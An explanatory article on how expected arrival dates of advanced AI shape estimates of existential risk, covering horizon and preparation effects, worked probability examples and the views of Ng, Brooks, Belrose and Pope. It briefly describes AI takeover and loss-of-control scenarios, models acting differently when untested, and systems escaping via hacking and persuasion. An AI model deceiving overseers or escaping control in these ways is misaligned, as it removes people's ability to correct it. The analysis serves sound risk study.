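# How long AI timelines lower estimates of AI risk through expected preparation time

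## What timelines, risk estimates and controllability mean

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tend to estimate either when AI will match human abilities or how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or permanently take control of the future from humans. The second kind depends on the first because AI can't cause these outcomes until someone builds it. But a probability given alone doesn't show how much the forecaster's expected date affected it.

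Two people can give the same estimate of AI risk while disagreeing about most of what a government would want to know, including when powerful AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control. Suppose each says that AI has a 1% chance of destroying humanity by 2100. The first thinks there is about a 2% chance that anyone will build AI powerful enough to do it this century, but a 50% chance of disaster if someone does. The second thinks such AI will almost certainly exist within ten years, but that keeping it under control will be a fairly ordinary engineering problem, with perhaps a 1% chance of fatal failure.

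Researchers often call a figure like this P(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes each P(doom) as one person's subjective judgment that combines, by no standard method, factors such as when advanced AI will come, how hard it will be to make safe and how well institutions will cope. Published estimates range from near zero to above 90%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites the AI researchers Yann LeCun, whose estimate is effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99%.

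### Dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. An example would be a single system able to take over the desk work of an accountant, a physicist and a novelist. More exact definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, requires performance equal to or above that of humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Field requires AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?"), presents this definition alongside competing ones. A system might meet one definition but not another. For example, it might surpass every living physicist at physics but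 run a small office badly.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. In the scores Wu collects, the model got 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and 41.4% on a benchmark closer to real office work. People could reasonably disagree about whether the model is AGI, depending on which score they care about most.

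An arrival date is the date at which AI with a stated ability first exists. For AI that can beat the world chess champion in a match, it was 1997. A timeline is a person's probability distribution over an unknown arrival date. One person's timeline for AGI might put 10% on its arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100, with the remaining 20% on later dates or never. In conversation, people usually give only the median, 2045, and leave out the 20%, although that part may lower a risk estimate the most. The years before the arrival date are the preparation time, in which people can get research, law and institutions ready.

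### Probabilities of catastrophe

A risk estimate is a stated probability that AI causes a named outcome by a named year, such as "a 1% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100". The probability depends heavily on both the outcome and the year.

The outcome in a risk estimate is often an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second can happen without anyone dying. Many writers would count a future in which AI systems permanently make every important decision, but others would not, or not always. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026), a philosophical analysis of the ways humanity might survive, counts extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of the power to make meaningful choices. It leaves out a milder case in which AI systems hold political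 control but people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Two people could agree about what will happen and still give different risk estimates because only one of them counts that milder case.

An estimate's horizon is the last year it covers. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2120, and expects it to end badly, can report a risk near zero by 2100 and a very high one by 2200. The choice of horizon matters even to people who think the risk in any one year is small. If AI carried a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year from now on, the total risk would be about 7% by 2100 and about 86% over two thousand years. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a horizon of a few thousand years, and they are pessimistic about controlling AI partly because small yearly risks add up over that time.

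A conditional estimate is a risk estimate that assumes something else happens, such as "If AGI arrives by 2070, the chance of existential catastrophe is 10%." The woman in the opening example gave an overall estimate of 1%, but her conditional estimate was 50%. The man's conditional estimate was about 1%. Asking for the conditional estimate is the quickest way to tell their views apart.

Many of the published numbers come from AI researchers, and many from superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-range questions such as elections and ceasefires. It is doubtful that such a record carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and that astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and a long record of small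 impacts. Forecasters have no comparable record or trusted theory for human extinction through AI, so they have to rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the usual scoring methods barely penalize overestimates of very rare events, so a forecaster who says 1% can have as good a record as one who says one in a million.

That is a serious objection to governments treating the numbers as measurements. It is weaker when the aim is to find out what people believe and why, since a guess can still be an honest report of a belief. But it does mean that a third kind of person may give an estimate of 1%, someone who has no particular view about dates or control and picked the smallest number that came to mind.

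### Two separate reasons for a low estimate

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the steps in the standard argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. First, some AI systems will, in the not-too-distant future, be capable enough to pose the risk. Some of those will develop goals that conflict with human goals. Some of these will seek power to reach their goals, and they will succeed in disempowering humanity. The first step is about whether and when AI becomes capable enough, and the rest are about what happens once it does. A person can accept either part and reject the other.

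Timeline skeptics reject the first step. They believe that AI able to threaten human control is many decades away or will never come. For example, someone might see today's models stall on long, vaguely specified jobs and expect that to take fifty more years to fix. Because the definition concerns AI that can threaten human control, a person can accept Huang's claim about AGI and still be a timeline skeptic. How far apart AGI and AI of that kind are is disputed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that AI of roughly human-level intelligence could be an existential threat without being superintelligent. If they are right, the gap is small.

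Controllability optimism is the belief that humans will probably keep control of very capable AI once it exists. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly refers to humans no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

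Optimism about AI risk rests mainly on trust in either alignment research or oversight. Alignment research is the technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In a typical experiment, researchers train a model and then check whether it behaves differently when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. Trust in oversight is the expectation that people will catch and disable a system that has the wrong goals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes alignment from oversight. The distinction matters because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but a badly aligned one may too if the safeguards around it are strong enough. Researchers dispute whether safeguards can be strong enough for highly capable systems.

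Timeline skepticism and controllability optimism answer different questions, and all four combinations of answers are consistent.

| | Humans would probably keep control | Humans would probably lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **AI able to threaten control is many decades away, or will never come** | Low risk by 2100. The danger is remote, and people could handle it anyway. | Low risk by 2100, and possibly a very high one by 2300. Only the date keeps the number down. |
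| **AI able to threaten control is near** | Low risk by 2100. The AI comes soon and people manage it. | High risk by 2100. |

Three of the four cells lead to a low risk estimate for 2100. The top-right cell is the easiest of these to overlook. Someone in that cell agrees with the most alarmed people in the field about what powerful AI would do, and disagrees with them only about when it will arrive.

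Other sources make a similar distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts who find catastrophe implausible argue either that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Field asked AI experts to rate two separate statements, "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" and "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

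Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the fullest version, listing four ways for humanity to survive. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity may ban the research. Extremely powerful AI may have goals that don't lead it to harm people. Or people may reliably detect and disable systems with the goal of destroying them. Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so they calculate P(doom) by multiplying the chances that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Giving every safeguard a 50% chance of working produces a P(doom) of about 6%. A 90% chance for each produces 0.01%, and a 10% chance for each produces about 66%.

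Under their arithmetic, a skeptic about AI progress and an optimist about control can reach the same estimate of risk. Suppose the skeptic gives scientific barriers a 90% chance of saving humanity and each of the other three safeguards a 10% chance. Multiplying the four chances of failure (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) gives a risk of about 7%. If the optimist instead gives oversight 90% and each of the others 10%, the risk is the same, because the order of the factors doesn't affect the product.

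Their scheme has no category for people who think dangerous AI will come, but late. Over a horizon of a few thousand years, expecting it eighty years later barely lowers a risk estimate, and only expecting it never to come lowers the estimate much. If the horizon is 2100, however, the same delay can be almost the whole reason an estimate is low.

### Whether optimism about control depends on the date

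Optimism about controlling AI may or may not depend on when someone expects it to arrive. Some optimists think that AI systems are tools without drives of their own, or that an off switch will keep working however clever the system is. Those reasons don't depend on whether AI comes in 2028 or 2080. Others expect humans to keep control because they expect decades of alignment research, legislation and practice with weaker systems before the dangerous ones exist. The question is which kind of optimism is more common.

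One can test whether a person's optimism depends on timelines by asking her to estimate the risk twice, first assuming that AI arrives in 2080 and then assuming that it arrives in 2028. If the two estimates match, her optimism doesn't depend on the date. If the 2028 estimate is much higher, part of her apparent confidence that AI can be controlled came from expecting to have time to prepare.

When timelines change, it matters whether an estimate of controllability depends on preparation time. Someone might give a 20% chance that AI able to threaten human control arrives before 2100, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does, which makes her risk estimate 1%. After a few years of rapid progress, she raises the chance of arrival to 80%. If her 5% doesn't depend on when the AI arrives, her risk estimate rises to 4%. But if she chose 5% because she expected half a century of preparation, and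 would say 15% with only a decade, her risk estimate rises to 12%. The shorter timeline then raises it both by making the AI more likely to arrive before 2100 and by making people less likely to be ready.

Heninger (2022), in *Against a general factor of doom*, suspects that many people's beliefs about AI move together because they first settle on how gloomy they feel and then answer every particular question to match, whether it concerns timelines, the difficulty of alignment or the competence of governments. He offers this as a vague impression, without good evidence. He recommends answering each question independently, combining the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimating P(doom). In the first reply to the essay, a commenter objects that timelines and P(doom) ought to correlate, because a shorter timeline leaves the world less time to prepare and to correct mistakes.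 Both explanations could apply to the same person, and the correlation between early dates and high risk estimates would look the same under either.

The man in the opening example is a cleaner test because he already expects powerful AI within ten years, so news that it will come in three hardly changes the chance that it arrives before 2100. If the news still raises his risk estimate, and he hasn't become more pessimistic in general, he must have been counting on the other seven years for preparation.

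## Three ways a late arrival date lowers a risk estimate

A short formula shows where the arrival date enters a risk estimate. Divide the future into periods. For each one, estimate how likely AI of the stated ability is to arrive then, and how likely a catastrophe is if it does. Multiply the two numbers for each period, then add up the products as far as the horizon. If p(t) is the chance of arrival at date t, c(t) is the chance of catastrophe given arrival at t, and H is the horizon, the risk by H is

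R(H) = Σ p(t) × c(t), where the sum runs over all dates t up to H.

Adding the products doesn't count anything twice, because AI of a given ability can arrive for the first time only once. The p(t) up to the horizon H usually add up to less than 100%. The remaining probability, that the AI arrives after H or never, adds nothing to the sum. Strictly, c(t) should leave out catastrophes that happen after H. For example, an estimate for 2100 shouldn't include a disaster in 2110 caused by AI that arrived in 2098. The examples below avoid this problem by assuming that any catastrophe follows soon after arrival.

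Someone who expects AI to arrive late can get a low risk estimate R(H) in three ways. Little of the arrival probability p(t) may fall before the horizon H. The risk given arrival, c(t), may be lower for later arrival dates. Or a single belief may lead her both to expect a late arrival and to assign a low c(t).

### The horizon effect

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI able to overpower humanity is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2050 to 2150, and has a 40% chance of causing catastrophe whenever it arrives. Half of that range falls before 2100, so she puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. If she moves the whole range fifty years later, her estimate of the risk by 2100 falls to zero, even though she still thinks the AI has a 40% chance of causing catastrophe when it arrives.

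This effect disappears when the estimate has no end date. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance of doom, with no end date. He also sees about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause in AI development in time, and he considers lowering his estimate to 12% because of it. He decides against it, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, perhaps by centuries, and "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". A pause that postponed doom past 2100 would lower an estimate that stops at that year.

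### The preparation effect

The preparation effect works through c(t), which falls if people use the extra years to get better at controlling AI. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese guesses that superintelligent AI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He reasons that the chance might be 90% or more with no alignment research, that the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century already assumes a serious effort to reduce the risk, and that the field in 2022 was somewhere between those two levels of effort.

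McAleese then supposes that each year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so that solving the problem takes about fifty years. On that assumption, AI that arrives in 2032 has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and AI that arrives in 2062 has a 10% chance. The decline may not be steady, since progress could slow once researchers have solved the easier problems, or speed up as more people join the field and as they learn what kind of system they will have to align. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel out, and calls his numbers very uncertain. His estimates fall much faster than those of elifland, a forecaster on the forum LessWrong, who gives 65% for AGI before 2025 and 45% for AGI after 2060.

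*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models catastrophe as a hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened yet. Monthly hazards add up, and a total hazard of x gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−x). Safety research lowers the hazard from every later system. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39. Research that halves this hazard lowers the chance to 50%, and a second halving lowers it to 29%. For someone who starts at 10%, the first halving lowers the chance to about 5%. Two people can therefore agree on how much research lowers the hazard and still have very different slopes for c(t) when measured in percentage points.

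Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, so estimates of the effect rely on judgment. Alexander estimates a 20-percentage-point difference in risk between a very good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work, and a mediocre team rushed by its company. Time accounts for only part of that difference.

### An example with both effects

Suppose Anna gives a 20% chance that AI able to overpower humanity arrives before 2050, a 40% chance that it arrives between 2050 and 2100, and a 40% chance that it arrives later. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it arrives before 2050, because people will have had little time to prepare, and at 2% if it arrives between 2050 and 2100. Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is therefore 0.20 × 10% + 0.40 × 2%, or 2.8%.

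The possibility of arrival before 2050 accounts for 2.0 of those 2.8 points, even though Anna thinks it unlikely. Her median date falls after 2050, so someone who knew only that date would miss most of the risk in her estimate. *AGI x-risk timelines*, a forum essay, objects to planning around medians for a similar reason and argues that a 10% chance of AGI within ten years is enough to call the situation crunch time.

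After several years of fast progress, Anna changes her three chances of arrival to 80%, 15% and 5%. The table shows what happens to her estimate and to Ben's. Ben has the same timeline but puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% whenever the AI arrives.

| | Chance of catastrophe given arrival | Risk by 2100, old timeline | Risk by 2100, new timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna, ignoring preparation** | 4.67% at every date | 2.8% | 4.4% |
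| **Anna, counting preparation** | 10% before 2050, 2% in 2050–2100 | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| **Ben** | 1% at every date | 0.6% | 0.95% |

The 4.67% in the first row is Anna's old average, her 2.8% risk divided by the 60% chance of arrival before 2100. Holding it fixed isolates the horizon effect. The chance of arrival by 2100 rises from 60% to 95%, which raises her risk to 4.4%. But Anna thinks AI would be less safe in 2040 than in 2080. When her c(t) depends on the date, the sum becomes 0.80 × 10% + 0.15 × 2%, or 8.3%, with the lost preparation time adding 3.9 points.

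The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. Suppose Anna first keeps the chance of arrival by 2100 at 60% but shifts most of it to before 2050, in the new proportions. Her average c(t) rises to about 8.7% and her risk to 5.2%, so lost preparation accounts for only 2.4 points and the horizon effect for the other 3.1. About 1.4 points belong to both effects, because the arrivals she has moved to before 2100 are also mostly early ones. In this example, the preparation effect accounts for between 2.4 and 3.9 points, depending on whether it includes the overlap.

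Ben's estimate rises by more than half but stays below 1%. A change in the date could raise it to 1% at most, even if he became certain that the AI would arrive next year, whereas Anna's estimate could reach 10%.

### A common cause

A late date and a low c(t) can also occur together without either causing the other. In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 forecasters skeptical of AI risk, most of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned about it. The two groups spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. One skeptic, under the pseudonym James, expected that AGI would take longer to arrive than people think, then take time to become misaligned, and then take a long time to kill everyone. The first delay makes his arrival date late,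 and the other two lower his c(t).

Some of the skeptics' other expectations could have the same double effect. For example, many gave weight to the possibility that AI will remain more like a tool than an agent, with effects similar to those of the internet. Someone who believes this will expect AI with dangerous goals of its own to arrive late, if ever, and will also expect the AI that does arrive to be easy to control. Hearing that a very capable tool will exist in 2035 instead of 2085 gives him no reason to change his c(t), because it never depended on having those fifty years to prepare.

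Real news of an early arrival is different, because people learn more from it than a date. If AGI appeared in 2035, James would have some evidence that the world doesn't always change slowly, which would also weaken his reasons for a low c(t). To an observer, this would look just like a preparation effect.

Suppose Clara thinks there is an 80% chance that the world changes slowly. In that world, AI able to overpower humanity has a 10% chance of arriving before 2050 and a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe once it arrives. She gives the other 20% to a fast-changing world, in which the AI has a 90% chance of arriving before 2050 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe once it arrives. Within each world, the risk is the same whenever the AI arrives, so preparation time makes no difference. But if Clara assumes the AI arrives before 2050, she will infer that she probably lives in the fast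 world and put the risk of catastrophe at about 7.1%. If she assumes it arrives later, she will put the risk at about 0.8%. Her estimate falls as steeply as Anna's, but for a different reason, which is that a later arrival makes the slow world more likely.

### The fixed-ability test

We can't distinguish Anna from Clara by asking each for her risk estimate twice, once with an early arrival date and once with a late one. A better test also specifies what the AI can do and changes only its arrival date. Each of these conditions rules out a reason other than preparation for the estimates to differ.

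The question should describe the AI by its abilities, such as doing scientific research better than any human, working for months without supervision and copying itself to other computers. Otherwise, people may picture a better chatbot when they hear 2035 and a vastly superhuman system when they hear 2085. To remove the horizon effect, the question should ask about catastrophe within a fixed time after arrival, such as twenty years, instead of by 2100. It should also give a reason for the arrival date without changing the person's other beliefs, such as a lucky discovery in one laboratory. Research, laws and institutions should be in whatever state the person expects them to have reached by that date, since the test is supposed to measure their effect.

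Any difference between the two answers is then the preparation effect. Anna says 10% for 2040 and 2% for 2080. Ben says 1% for both years. Clara has no new evidence about which world she lives in, so she gives her overall average of 2.4% for both years.

Without the last condition, the error can also go in the opposite direction. In the comments below elifland's table, a forecaster with short timelines explains why his risk estimates for late AGI were higher than he expected. When he imagined AGI arriving in 2042, he was partly imagining ordinary slow progress and partly a strange history in which a frightening accident in 2025 led to a fifteen-year ban that ended when North Korea built AGI. Histories like the second seemed especially dangerous to him. He still thought he would be more optimistic if he shared the longer timelines of certain other forecasters, so his conditional estimates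 showed only part of the benefit he saw in a later date.

Rosenberg and colleagues had the same problem. They asked participants how various events before 2030 would change their estimates, and concluded that most had considered everything each event would imply about the world, not just the event's own effect. If the US government passed strict AI rules, for example, the rules might lower the risk, but their passage might also mean that AI had become alarming enough to force the government to act. Alexander takes care to avoid this in *My AI Opinions*. When he estimates the chance of a successful US–Chinese pause, he imagines the American government "magically changing" its policy, and explicitly leaves aside the crises that might cause the change in reality.

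This wording has a drawback. *Forecasting the way I think about it* argues that holding everything else equal is hardly forecasting, because the imagined world never comes about and nobody can score the answer. So the test can show what someone's estimate depends on, but not whether it is right. People may also misjudge their own beliefs. Many of the concerned forecasters in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* didn't expect particular AI policies to change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project and gave policymakers' growing attention as a reason.

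### Which arrival date counts

An arrival date may refer to AGI or to later AI that could overpower humanity, and the years between the two are also preparation time. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of existing by 2034. He separately estimates the wait from AGI to the point of no return, when people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that tried to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this wait is shorter than three years, 50% that it is shorter than ten and 75% that it is shorter than fifty, which leaves a 25% chance of at least fifty years to prepare after AGI arrives.

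The years after AGI arrives may be worth more than the years before it, because researchers can study a real system instead of guessing what it will look like. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds this into a model of when to launch advanced AI. He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress before AGI, very rapid progress for the first weeks or months afterwards, and fast progress for about another year. It then returns to roughly its old pace for several years and finally becomes very slow. On these assumptions, a two-year pause after AGI would capture most of the fast progress, while a two-week pause would miss most of it, even though the launch dates would differ by less than two years.

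Bostrom's schedule is an assumption, and it helps with AI that could overpower humanity only to the extent that such AI resembles the first AGI. The years in between may also be dangerous. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a scenario in which half of the total hazard comes from the time people spend living with each level of capability.

Preparation time can also run out before AI takes over. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so, which might be years before anyone deploys AGI. In one of his examples, AI that is good at little except persuasion makes politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. In another, a laboratory has safely contained a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how to align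 it and competitors are about to release their own. In either case, a forecaster who counted the years until the takeover would overestimate the time left to prepare.

The meaning of c(t) depends on which arrival date the formula uses. If it uses the arrival of AGI, c(t) may be low because someone is confident that people would control AI able to overpower humanity, or because she believes such AI will arrive many decades after AGI. The fixed-ability test should therefore describe AI that could overpower humanity, and the person taking it should say how long after AGI she expects such AI to arrive.

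### "Never" and "not this century"

Someone who says that AI able to overpower humanity will never arrive sets every p(t) to zero, so her risk estimate is zero at every horizon. Extending the horizon to the year 3000 would change the estimate of someone who expects the AI in 2150, but not hers. Her view of c(t) can't be inferred from her estimate either, because the formula multiplies c(t) by zero. She can still answer the fixed-ability test if she is willing to suppose that the AI exists. She might say that humanity would be doomed, or that people would switch the AI off. She might also refuse to answer if she thinks that such AI is as impossible as a perpetual-motion machine.

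In practice, "never" usually means "probably never". Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants when, if ever, AI would have displaced humans as the main force that determines the future. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never", which the researchers interpret as a less than 50% chance that it would ever happen. That leaves room for a substantial long-run risk. The question also concerns the outcome of a struggle for control, not only what AI can do. AI will never displace humans if nobody can build a system capable of it, or if people build one and keep it under control, so a timeline skeptic and a controllability optimist could both have answered "never".

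The second hard case is a forecaster whose risk is low by 2100 but high over a thousand years. The skeptics were like this as a group. The researchers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included human extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The skeptics' median estimates were 7.6% before 2100, 12% between 2100 and 2200, and 20% between 2200 and 3023. The concerned group put 35% before 2100 and only 4% on the rest of the millennium. For the whole thousand years, the medians were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. (The medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.)

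Most of the skeptics' risk lies beyond 2100, so an estimate that stops at 2100 leaves it out, as the horizon effect predicts. Their risk runs at about 10% per century until 2100 and 12% in the next century, and falls to between 2% and 3% per century only after 2200. If they also expected each decade of preparation to make AI much safer, one might expect their risk to fall soon after 2100. The later fall is evidence against a large preparation effect, but only weak evidence, because the chance of arrival could be rising while c(t) falls, which would keep their product steady.

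The thousand-year risk estimate also sets a minimum for the average c(t). The chances of arrival can't add up to more than 100%, so someone who estimates a 30% risk over the whole period must have an average c(t) of at least 30%, provided that weaker AI couldn't cause the same outcomes. Even if her estimate for 2100 is low, she can't be very confident that humans would keep control.

The skeptics' estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100, a narrower outcome, was only 0.12%. Whether that reflects confidence in control depends on the arrival date used in the formula. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. If that counts as arrival, the average c(t) is only about 0.13%, which suggests extreme confidence in control. But the skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans was 2450, against 2045 for the concerned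 group. They expected a long tail of important tasks to still need people, physical skills to lag behind mental ones, and companies or governments to leave some powerful AI unused. If arrival instead means AI that could take over despite these obstacles, the chance of arrival before 2100 may be very small, and 0.12% is compatible with a high c(t).

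## Who relies on preparation time and who does not

The argument that a late arrival date makes AI safer has four premises:

1. AI that could escape human control is decades away.
2. Technical research done in the meantime will work on that AI.
3. Laws and institutions will adapt in the meantime.
4. Waiting brings no new danger large enough to cancel the gain.

If all four premises are true, humans will probably keep control of such AI when it arrives. The argument depends on premise 1, which supplies the time to prepare, but it might hold without premise 2 or premise 3, since excellent research could make up for slow legislatures, or the reverse.

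Premise 1 is usually a claim about what is likely, so it leaves some chance of an early arrival. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, an online essay, argues that nobody can be confident that superintelligence is more than a decade away, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. In January 2026 a commenter called fergusq objected that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the next decade should get little of the probability. This objection is compatible with the 1% estimate, because someone who thought superintelligence equally likely to arrive in any of the next 500 years would also give it a 1% chance within five.

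### Ng and Brooks

The best-known defense of premise 1 is a comparison by Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and the education company Coursera. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he doesn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, and people would then have to deal with it, but it's "just not productive to work on that right now". He said evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference on March 9, 2016, and he made it again in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

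Ng's comparison relies on premise 1 but not on premise 2. He thought it was pointless to start safety research and assumed that people would deal with the danger once it was close enough to study, not that decades of research would make AI safe. That works only if people can tell when the danger is close. But in a Quora answer, which HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng wrote that AI researchers all hope for a breakthrough and that none of them can predict when one will come. If so, an expected wait of several centuries could become much shorter without much warning.

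By December 2023 Ng was making a different argument. His *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* estimated the chance of human extinction through an AI takeover in the next 100 years by breaking it into three steps. He gave less than a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, partly because he thought current systems already understand that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. He gave less than a 1% chance that other leading AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than a 1% chance that the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone. Multiplied together, these give a chance of less than one in ten million.

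None of Ng's three steps is about the arrival of dangerous AI, so someone who expected it next year could use the same three numbers and get the same answer. Ng comes closest to relying on preparation in the second step, where he mentions society's growing ability to identify AI risks. He presents the calculation as an illustration with debatable assumptions, and it covers only extinction, not other kinds of existential catastrophe. Still, it shows that his confidence no longer depended on dangerous AI being centuries away, as in his Mars comparison.

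Ng's stated dates have moved closer since 2015, though they aren't strictly comparable, because he was talking about AI that turns evil in 2015 and about AGI in 2025. In a November 2025 letter in his newsletter, The Batch (2025), he wrote that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can is "still decades away or longer". He gave a similar forecast in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. His view of the danger has barely changed. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), he described takeover scenarios as based less on science than on science fiction, and on September 17, 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science", according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026).

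Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, relies more heavily on preparation time. In an essay on mistaken predictions, Brooks (2017) wrote that AGI is possible in principle but "far, far further away" than many pundits think. As part of his evidence, he noted that no program could then understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, but coding models surpassed that level years ago.

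The same essay has arguments that don't mention dates. Brooks thinks nobody could ever build a machine clever enough to subvert human society but unable to see that it was causing trouble for the people it served. He also points out that people lived and worked with horses for thousands of years without proving a theorem about them, although horses are stronger than humans and have desires of their own. But the dispute is about machines that could out-plan their owners, which horses can't do.

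His most relevant argument is that long before anyone builds a malevolent superintelligence, people will have lived with many weaker machines, first annoying ones and then some that are fairly unpleasant. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) brought the essay to a wider audience, including the point that a series of smaller disruptions lets people build up the skills to cope. This is a version of premises 2 and 3 in which people prepare through practice. It requires the machines to develop slowly, which isn't quite the same as the dangerous ones being far off. Fifty years of increasingly difficult machines would give legislators and engineers several chances to learn from mistakes. If the same sequence took three years, the next machine might arrive before anyone had finished investigating the last one.

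Brooks hasn't shortened his timelines. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he judged that his 2018 predictions, which many readers had considered pessimistic about technology, had been "a little too optimistic". In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he kept 2048 as the earliest date for a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog. He also still expected no robot before 2050 to understand its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans. But AI doesn't need a body or a dog's attentiveness to escape human control. A system that ran on rented servers and was very good at hacking and persuasion might escape, so premise 1 could be false even if all these predictions come true.

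Brooks expects control of language models to matter much sooner. He predicts that from 2026 to 2035 people will surround them with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in". He says nobody has invented most of it yet, and he expects the arms races to be in this area.

### Optimists who need little or no extra time

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, published "AI is easy to control" in November 2023. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1% because of how developers train AI. Developers can read every number inside a neural network, whereas a parent or employer can reward a person's behavior but can't see or edit the brain that produces it. During training, an algorithm works out how a small change in each number would affect the network's score on an example, then adjusts all the numbers to improve the score. Developers also choose everything the network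 learns from and can rerun an experiment as often as their budget allows. Belrose and Pope call such systems white boxes and conclude that even superhuman AI should be easier to control than people.

If that is right, it applies to AI built in 2028 as much as to AI built in 2080. Pope has also argued against one reason for thinking that stronger systems will be different, the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more capable and its values diverge from human ones. His essay on it won a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy in September 2023. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* describes the essay and quotes Pope as one of a group who "do not think we are doomed from AI". Without a sudden jump in capability, control methods that work on one generation of systems should mostly work on the next. Belrose and Pope can therefore hold something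 like premise 2 without relying on decades of preparation.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, makes two main objections. One is that almost all of Pope and Belrose's case would have to be discarded if developers trained future AI differently. Belrose's response in the comments was to "flatly deny" that the arguments require AGI to resemble a language model. They require only that developers shape it with some white-box method, instead of relying on prompts or on external rewards and punishments. Her answer covers a wide range of possible systems, but it doesn't settle how well the white-box advantage works. Nate Soares replied at the time that having all of a network's numbers is very different from understanding what they do.

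Byrnes's other objection is more directly about time. Byrnes would still be pessimistic if there were an easy technical way to control AI, because competing companies and governments might not use it. If a reliable safety method takes six months to apply and a rival is three months behind, the method does little good unless the two can agree to wait or a government makes them. Belrose and Pope don't need premise 1 for the technical problem, but they may still need something like premise 3 for the political one.

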